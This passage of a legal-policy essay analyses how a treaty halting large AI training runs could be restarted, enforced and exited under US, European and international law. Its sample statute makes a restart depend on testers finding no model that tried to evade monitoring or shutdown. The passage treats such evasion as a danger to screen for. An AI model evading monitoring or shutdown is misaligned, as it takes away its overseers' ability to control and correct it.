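The whaling moratorium shows what happens without such criteria. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to consider other limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission endorsed in 1994. But any new limit needs three quarters of the votes, and governments that oppose whaling on principle have never allowed one. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019. A halt on AI training could easily drag on and lose members in the same way if the treaty lets members refuse a restart for reasons unrelated to the danger that justified the halt.

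Developers may learn to satisfy the restart criteria without making their models safer, and the criteria may miss dangers that nobody foresaw. A restart should therefore require certification, but a national authority should be free to refuse it even when certification has been granted.

### Time limits

An expiry date prevents the kind of deadlock that kept the whaling moratorium in place. It also helps a clause pass review. The French Constitutional Council accepted majority votes on emergency visa rules partly because the rules would last no more than six months. The drawback is that an expiry date gives power to a single holdout, as with Finke's five-year agreement.

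Resolution 2231 addressed this problem. If a party to the Iran agreement complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no single country could stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the step invalid. Permission to restart training could work similarly, lapsing after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue it. The United States and China would probably each want protection against false complaints, because either could otherwise stop the other's training at will.

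Different decisions call for different time limits. An emergency reduction might last 30 days without national approval, as in the MIRI draft, while the halt itself might need renewal every five years.

### The Security Council as carrier

States could also put the halt in a Security Council resolution instead of a new treaty. The Council can bind all 193 UN members if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes the resolution. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' Charter duties priority over their duties under other treaties. The Council has made general rules before, such as Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups.

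Using the UN Security Council avoids new ratification votes, because governments accepted its authority when they joined the UN. Its decisions would also bind UN members that refuse to sign a halt treaty. Germany and Ireland would have no vote on the Council in most years, but that is already true for its other decisions. Scher and colleagues give the Council a smaller role. They list an appeal to it among the steps a state should normally try before using force against a forbidden project.

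The Security Council is a poor place for the whole system because a resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council passes another, which any permanent member can veto. Russia, France and the United Kingdom could therefore each block a restart, as could the United States and China. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 without an end date, and the broad trade embargo lasted until May 2003.

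The second problem is US law. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president enforce Security Council sanctions by order, but it covers economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals. It probably does not apply to an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas. Congress would still have to pass a ban, even though the resolution would remove the need for a vote on a treaty. A resolution would be more useful for extending an existing treaty to states outside it, for a fixed term that the Council could renew.

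### A US statute in outline

The following clauses combine several of these devices. They assume a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and a halt body that can certify when the conditions for a restart are met. The numbers in clause 2 are illustrative.

1. No one in the United States may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
2. The halt body may certify that (a) for 24 months in a row, testers from at least two countries examined the most capable permitted models and found none that tried to evade monitoring or shutdown; (b) inspectors can account for at least 95 percent of the advanced AI chips that the parties have declared; and (c) in unannounced drills, every monitored data centre stopped its training run within one hour.
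3. After that certification, the Secretary of Commerce may lift the ban for runs up to 10^25 FLOP, but only after finding independently that all three statements are true. The Secretary may refuse and must give reasons.
4. If the Secretary does not decide in time, the ban stays.
5. The Secretary may restore the ban for up to 30 days if new evidence contradicts any of the three findings.
6. If the treaty ends or the United States leaves it, the Secretary may act without a certification but must still make the findings.

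Clause 3 stops at 10^25 FLOP because tests on smaller models cannot show how a much larger one will behave. Raising that limit would take another Act of Congress. Clause 6 prevents China from keeping an American ban in force forever by refusing to certify, but the United States would have to give twelve months' notice and leave the treaty before the ban could end.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The halt body certifies the three statements and sends its records to the Secretary |
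| 5 | The Secretary publishes the certification and the records that are not secret |
| 35 | The period for public comments ends |
| 65 | The department's own testers report |
| 90 | The Secretary accepts or refuses, publishes reasons and notifies Congress |
| 120 | Last day to challenge the decision in court |
| 150 | If the Secretary accepted, runs up to 10^25 FLOP become lawful |

The 60 days after the Secretary's decision match the normal waiting period for major federal rules. Congress could stop the restart during that time, but only by passing a law that the president signs or by overriding a veto. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot overturn an executive decision, so a clause that let the Senate alone block a restart would be invalid.

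A 150-day procedure is quick compared with the ozone rules, but another country might restart training on the first day. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about eleven days, so a developer there could finish thirteen such runs before an American company could lawfully start. The treaty can prevent this by raising the limit for everyone 180 days after certification, the delay the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for technical changes. Each government would then have time to complete its own procedure, and the wait would not reduce safety. Lowering the limit cannot be delayed that long, so it needs a separate emergency clause.

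### Why the end of the treaty does not end the ban

If the United States and China agreed to end the treaty, Clause 1 would still be a federal statute, and a company that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would still break it. The treaty cannot create a ban in American courts without a statute, and for the same reason it cannot repeal that statute.

The Iran agreement worked this way. The UN sanctions ended when the inspectors reported. The American sanctions rested on separate statutes and orders, so President Obama had to waive or revoke the relevant ones. Congress had first given itself time to review the agreement. Most of the general American embargo remained in place. In 2018 President Trump restored the sanctions that Obama had lifted, while the UN resolution was still in force.

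The same is true in most other countries, since Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom would enforce a halt through their own statutes. A restart would be automatic only if the national statute provided for it or if the treaty was the only source of the ban, which could happen in the Netherlands.

### Automatic lifting and a vote in Congress

Congress could replace clauses 3 and 4 with a sentence that ends the ban 30 days after certification. A 1992 law on nuclear weapons testing is a precedent. It barred the United States from testing after September 1996, but provided that the ban would end immediately if a foreign state conducted a test. India's tests in May 1998 met that condition. The end of the ban did not oblige the United States to resume explosive testing, and it did not do so.

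The 1992 law restricted the government's own weapons, and its trigger was a fact that no foreign official had to evaluate. Certification involves more judgement. The government would defend the clause by citing cases on laws whose effect depends on an outside event, and it could add that the body only removes a burden. A developer facing prosecution would answer that the body also keeps the burden in place by withholding its certificate. If a court struck down the clause, the ban might fall too, or remain with no way to end it. Congress should therefore state which result it wants, or provide that the Secretary decides instead.

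The other alternative is to let Congress decide when to lift a halt. This raises almost no constitutional question, but Congress may never act. In the Senate, 41 members can normally prevent a final vote. Congress can adopt procedures that set a deadline for voting, and those it uses for trade agreements allow at most 90 days in session, which take roughly half a calendar year. But either house can change its own rules, and even if the vote took place, Congress could vote against a restart.

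| | The Secretary decides | Automatic | Congress votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time after certification | 150 days | 30 days | About half a year with a special procedure, otherwise no limit |
| Who makes the final decision | An American officer | The halt body | Both houses and the president |
| Constitutional risk in the US | Low | Moderate | Very low |
| Certainty for other governments | Moderate | High | Low |

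### Who could sue

A developer could challenge the original ban but would probably lose, because Congress enacted a precise limit on commercial activity. If the halt body refused to certify, the developer would have no effective way to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity in American courts and the Secretary would not yet have made a decision.

The developer has stronger legal options once the body certifies. If the Secretary missed the 90-day deadline, a court could order a decision. If the Secretary refused, the court could check whether the reasons matched the statute and the evidence. The usual remedy would be to send the decision back to the Secretary, so the developer might win its case and still have to wait. Congress should give the decision to the Secretary rather than the president because courts cannot review a president's decisions under the Administrative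 Procedure Act.

People who oppose a restart would find it harder to sue, because a safety group could not calculate its members' injuries as the environmental group did before the D.C. Circuit in the methyl bromide case. Congress could expressly allow such groups to sue, but it cannot remove the constitutional requirement of an injury. A company that operates close to the legal limit, or a competitor that the restart puts at a disadvantage, might have a better chance.

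If the ban lifted automatically, opponents would have even less to challenge in court, because there would be no agency decision to review. If lifting it required a vote of Congress, nobody could sue to make Congress act, and courts could review a law lifting the ban only on constitutional grounds.

### The designs compared

The table applies each state's test to each design. It assumes that national statutes apply the body's decisions to companies, that an American officer adopts every lower limit, and that developers can go to a national court.

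| Design | United States | Germany | France | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state can veto a lower limit | Passes | Passes; parliament can instruct its delegate | Probably passes | Probably passes without a referendum |
| Lower limit unless a state objects | Passes if a named officer must respond | Passes if parliament has time to act | Probably passes | Probably passes without a referendum |
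| Qualified majority moves the limit within a fixed range | Passes, but a refusal to adopt the limit breaches the treaty | Probably passes; a two-thirds vote is safer | Probably needs an amendment | Uncertain; a referendum is safer |
| Simplified route for listed technical changes | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes without a referendum |
| Emergency reduction for 30 days | Passes if the officer can refuse | Probably passes | Probably passes | Uncertain |
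| Certification, then a national decision to lift | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Certification lifts the national ban automatically | Uncertain | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes if the statute sets the criteria |
| National legislature must vote to lift | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Security Council resolution | Binds the state; Congress must still enact the ban | Probably needs no new transfer of powers | Probably needs no amendment | Probably needs no referendum |

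## When a constitution and the body's decision conflict

Careful drafting makes a conflict less likely but cannot rule one out. Years after a state joins, its legislature might let companies train again, its president might stop enforcing the ban, or its courts might annul a pause order. Under international law, the state is responsible in each case, because Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) bars a state from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The United States, France and Norway have never joined the convention, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats Article 27 as customary law, which binds them too.

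### Joining in breach of the constitution

Under a narrow exception in Article 46, a state can treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if it gave that consent in breach of a domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance and the breach must be manifest, meaning "objectively evident" to any state that follows normal practice and acts in good faith.

In a case the ICJ decided in 2002, Nigeria argued that it was not bound by a 1975 declaration on its sea boundary with Cameroon. Nigeria's head of state had signed the declaration, but Nigeria said its constitution had also required approval from the Supreme Military Council. The ICJ accepted that such a rule was fundamental but did not find the breach manifest, because a state must at least publicise a limit on its head of state's powers, and other states have no general duty to keep track of its constitutional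 law.

Most of the American objections to a halt body would not qualify under Article 46, which covers only the authority to conclude a treaty. The nondelegation doctrine and the Appointments Clause limit what power the government may give away and who may hold it.

A missing special majority is the kind of defect that could invalidate a state's consent to a treaty, but it would rarely be manifest, because a country's own lawyers often disagree about when the majority is required. Germany's constitutional judges split five to three over whether the patent court agreement needed one, and Norway's parliament relies on an exception to its requirement that is not in the constitution's text. France would have the strongest case for leaving a treaty on these grounds. If the Constitutional Council had published a decision that France must amend its constitution before joining, and the president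 ratified the treaty without the amendment, any foreign ministry could see the breach.

Under Article 45, a state also loses the right to object to the defect if it learns the facts and then accepts the treaty, expressly or by its conduct. A government that skips a referendum its own lawyers thought necessary, and then spends three years voting on training limits, has very probably accepted the treaty. Publicity about the defect makes it easier to call manifest, but also makes the state's delay harder to excuse.

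Article 44 makes the exception harder to use. A state must normally challenge the whole treaty. It can challenge a single clause only if the clause is separable, the clause was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and removing it would not leave them with an unjust bargain. Ireland could hardly reject the power to lower the training limit and still hold the other states to their promises, because those states would say they joined partly for that power.

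Article 47 is more useful to a cautious state. If a state notifies the others beforehand that its representative's authority is restricted, it can disown any consent the representative gives in breach of the restriction. The article covers consent to treaties and, unless the treaty provides otherwise, to agreements amending them. The US Senate could therefore require the president to notify China that the American member of the Executive Council may not accept an amendment without the Senate's approval. A new training limit probably doesn't count as an amendment, so the treaty would have to expressly extend the same protection to new limits.

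### When a legislature overrides the body

In 1966 the Security Council ordered UN members to impose an embargo on Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority had declared independence. The United States voted for the embargo, and the president made violations a crime. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, whose main clause barred the president from blocking imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States allowed imports of the same material from communist ones. The clause did not mention Rhodesia, but it let companies import Rhodesian chrome again because the United States was importing chromite from the Soviet Union, which had supplied 60 percent of America's metallurgical chromite in 1970.

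Charles Diggs, a member of Congress whom Rhodesia had refused to admit, sued with others to stop the imports. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted that some of the plaintiffs had standing, because the embargo was an attempt to help people in their position, but it ruled against them. The court found that Congress had acted in "blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings", and held that Congress may do so and that the other branches cannot prevent it. The plaintiffs had argued that the UN Charter is stronger than an ordinary treaty, so Congress could escape the embargo only by leaving the UN. The court saw no evidence that the United States had joined on those terms.

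The court applied a rule from the 1880s that when a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, American courts follow the later one. As a result, American firms were "legally not complying" with the sanctions, as Congress's audit agency, the GAO, put it. Congress restored the ban on Rhodesian chrome in March 1977, more than five years after lifting it.

Congress could end a halt in the same indirect way. A clause in a defence bill might forbid the president from stopping any American training run while comparable runs continue in China. An American veto in the halt body would not prevent this. The United States could have vetoed the Rhodesian embargo but chose to support it, and Congress later undermined it anyway.

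A second case extended the rule to judgments of an international court. In 1986 the ICJ held that American support for the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, was illegal and had to stop. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings. Congress then approved more money for the Contras, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution to enforce the judgment. Americans living in Nicaragua sued. In *Committee of U.S. Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan* (1988), the D.C. Circuit rejected the trial judge's view that the whole dispute was too political for a court, but still dismissed the case. It held that Congress's later decision to provide the money prevailed over the promise in the UN Charter to comply with the ICJ. It would be no harder for Congress to override a halt body's finding that the United States had broken the treaty.

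French, Dutch and Japanese courts rank treaties above statutes, even newer ones. A developer's rival could rely on that ranking in court only if the treaty were specific enough for a court to apply directly. Germany's rule is closer to that of the United States. In 2015 its constitutional court held that parliament may override an ordinary treaty with a later statute, even though doing so breaks international law.

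A president can also refuse without help from Congress. The American ban on TikTok took effect in January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and repeatedly extended that instruction for about a year until the app's Chinese owner gave up control of the American business. Courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a law. A president could decline to enforce a training ban in the same way, although developers would risk prosecution under the next president.

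The other parties to a halt would react faster than states did over Rhodesian chrome. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows any party to suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party". This fits a halt closely because each government gives up training only as long as its rivals do. The suspending state must normally give three months' notice, but can act sooner if the case is especially urgent. China could therefore suspend its obligations within weeks if an American statute breached the treaty.

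### When courts refuse

The best-known case of a court refusing to give effect to an international body's decision concerned Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN list. Kadi had not seen the evidence and had no court in which to challenge the listing. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It held that it could review whether an EU measure respected fundamental rights even if the measure carried out a binding Security Council resolution. It left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

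The EU gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. Its courts annulled that listing too, and in 2013 the Court of Justice confirmed the result because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations. By then the UN had taken Kadi off its list. The Security Council had also changed its procedure, creating an ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole committee votes to keep the name or a member takes the matter to the Council.

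A European developer could use *Kadi* against a pause order if an EU regulation applied it. The court accepted that officials may freeze assets without warning, because notice would let the owner move the money. A body could therefore probably pause a training run first and give reasons afterwards. Secret evidence would cause more trouble. The MIRI draft relies on governments to share intelligence about suspected violations, and Scher and colleagues suggest following the practice of intelligence agencies, which pass on shared information only with the permission of the agency that supplied it. If that agency refused, the EU's judges might see little more than they saw in Kadi's case. An independent reviewer with access to secret files would help, and the drafters should provide for one from the start.

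Italy's Constitutional Court went further in judgment 238/2014. Italian courts had allowed victims of Nazi war crimes to sue Germany. In 2012 the ICJ held that this violated Germany's state immunity, and Italy's parliament passed a statute requiring Italian judges to comply. The Constitutional Court struck down that statute in October 2014, holding that no international rule could enter Italian law if it left victims of such crimes without any court to hear them.

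The Italian lawsuits resumed, and in April 2022 Germany returned to the ICJ because Italian courts were about to force the sale of German state property in Rome. Within days the Italian government created a fund to pay the victims with state money and barred them from seizing German property. The Constitutional Court upheld this arrangement in 2023. A government could similarly settle a dispute over a halt by compensating a developer whose rights the body had ignored, as long as the training run stayed halted in the meantime.

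A court may refuse to act on an international body's decision because it finds that the country accepted the body's authority unconstitutionally, as happened in Sri Lanka. Nallaratnam Singarasa was serving 35 years for terrorism offences after being convicted on the basis of a confession that he said was obtained through torture. In 2004 the UN Human Rights Committee found his trial unfair and called for his release or a retrial. In 2006 Sri Lanka's Supreme Court refused to reopen the case. It held that the president had no power to accept the committee's complaints procedure in 1997, because doing so gave judicial power to an outside body without the approval that the constitution required. It added that the acceptance did not bind Sri Lanka even as a state.

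That last statement had no effect abroad. Sri Lanka did not withdraw from the complaints procedure, and the committee went on deciding cases against it. Under Article 45, the government would have struggled to rely on the judgment later, because it knew of the alleged defect and stayed in the procedure. Singarasa lost even though he was asking for less than a halt body would demand, since the committee's findings are not formally binding.

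The Security Council changed its procedure after *Kadi* because it needed European banks to enforce its sanctions. A halt body would depend even more on a few countries. If a German court found that the body had exceeded its powers, the other parties might adjust the procedure to keep Germany in. A similar ruling in the United States would be much more dangerous, because most of the world's AI chips are there and the ruling could free the largest developers from the body's orders at once. *Medellín* suggests that an international judgment would have little effect after such a ruling. Texas executed José Medellín in August 2008, although the ICJ's judgment still bound the United States.

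### Who may withdraw the United States

The Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress generally shared the decision to withdraw during the 19th century, but during the 20th it became normal for presidents to withdraw alone.

The Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether a president can end a treaty alone. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), six justices agreed to dismiss the case but did not agree on why. Four thought the question was political and not for judges to decide. Justice Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress itself had taken no formal action against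 the president, but said the Court would have a duty to decide if Congress did. Justice Marshall gave no reasons.

Most scholars now accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval if the treaty permits withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), an essay by the law professor Harold Koh, rejects any such general power and argues that the rule should depend on the subject of the agreement. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that the power belongs exclusively to the president and that Congress cannot restrict it. President Trump withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over its members' territory, without giving the 120 days' advance notice that Congress had required. In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the Senate's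 consent, but no court has tested that law.

The NATO law is a useful model for a halt because it would create the direct conflict between Congress and the president that Powell found missing in *Goldwater*. The other obstacle has been finding someone with standing to sue. The MIRI draft might unintentionally remove that obstacle, since American companies would lose their chips if the United States withdrew. The four justices in *Goldwater* distinguished that case from the challenge to President Truman's seizure of the steel industry, partly because private owners had brought the steel case and the seizure had obvious effects at home. Withdrawal from a halt would look much more like the steel seizure, because it would also harm private companies at home.

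A foreign government cannot easily rely on these limits. In a guest post in Krepon's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the arms control lawyer David Koplow asks whether the other parties can resist a withdrawal that broke domestic law. The Vienna Convention has no equivalent of Article 46 for leaving a treaty. A national court can sometimes stop an unlawful withdrawal before the notice period ends. In February 2017 a South African court held that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court, and the government revoked its notice the next month.

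American commitments can end quickly. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention. Most of the bodies only advise or fund projects, so these withdrawals are weak evidence of how a president would treat a security treaty with China.

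The UN climate convention is a closer comparison, because the Senate approved it in 1992 without opposition. It requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and the American exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). But Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* points out that the United States had already stopped attending key meetings in 2025 and had failed to file a mandatory emissions report. A notice period protects the other parties only if the departing state meets its obligations until it leaves. The same analysis argues that the Senate's original consent survives, so a later president could rejoin without another vote. If so, a president could also rejoin a halt treaty that a hostile predecessor had left, without winning two thirds of the Senate again.

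### Leaving without the chips

The MIRI draft makes leaving far harder than these treaties do. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must help the other parties ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place every chip cluster larger than sixteen H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment, under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and an explanation.

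An American president would struggle to carry this out. Companies own most of the chips, so Congress would have to authorise the removal and the Fifth Amendment would require compensation. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, compensation for a single cluster of 100,000 would be roughly $3.1 billion. Because the Council acts by consensus, China could also reject every storage site the United States proposed, leaving destruction as the only option. If Congress refused to pay or to authorise the removal, the United States would leave in breach of the treaty.

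These terms could encourage cheating. A government that wants to train again can give notice of withdrawal and lose its chips, or it can stay in the treaty, keep the chips and quietly stop enforcing the ban. If that government is the United States or China, it can also block a formal finding against itself. The draft addresses this mainly through Article XII, which lets parties sabotage or attack a dangerous project whether or not its host state is still in the treaty.

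Several courts have accepted transfers of power partly because the state could take the power back. The German court called the right to end CETA's provisional application a last safeguard, and the French Constitutional Council objected to a treaty that had no exit. A government defending the MIRI draft would say that it passes this test, because any party can leave on its own judgement. A slow or expensive exit has never by itself counted as a legal barrier. Nobody doubted Britain's right to leave the European Union, though it took more than three and a half years to leave after its referendum and agreed to a settlement of roughly £30 billion.

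The comparison fails because a state that left the MIRI treaty would recover less than Britain did when it left the EU. Britain regained the powers it had transferred and could use them when the transition period ended eleven months after it left. A state that left the treaty would regain the legal right to set its own training limit but would have no large clusters to train on. The sixth clause of the sample US statute, which lets the Secretary lift the ban after withdrawal, would then be almost useless. In its Lisbon judgment, the German court also said that other states may not prevent a member from leaving the EU. A German judge could reasonably see the threat of force in Article XII as an attempt to prevent a state from leaving. The mutual kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention as an option would be worse, because a foreign government could destroy the chips before the exit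 took effect.

The threat of force is also legally doubtful once a state has left. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The remaining parties would reply that the state accepted Article XII in writing when it joined. But the UN Charter restricts the use of force regardless of what another treaty says, so they would still have to show that their attack was self-defence or get the Security Council's authorisation.

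The exit terms therefore considerably weaken the argument from reversibility, though probably not enough to defeat it in a court that asks only whether a withdrawal clause exists. The conflict is hard to avoid because the draft's purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including a state that has changed its mind. Drafters could reduce the conflict by having a neutral country store the chips for a fixed period, such as two years, while the owners keep title. They could also let a party leave and keep its chips under inspection if the Council amends the treaty without that party's consent. This would give Germany and Japan a workable exit if the Council used the amendment clause, which is the one their constitutions make hardest to accept.
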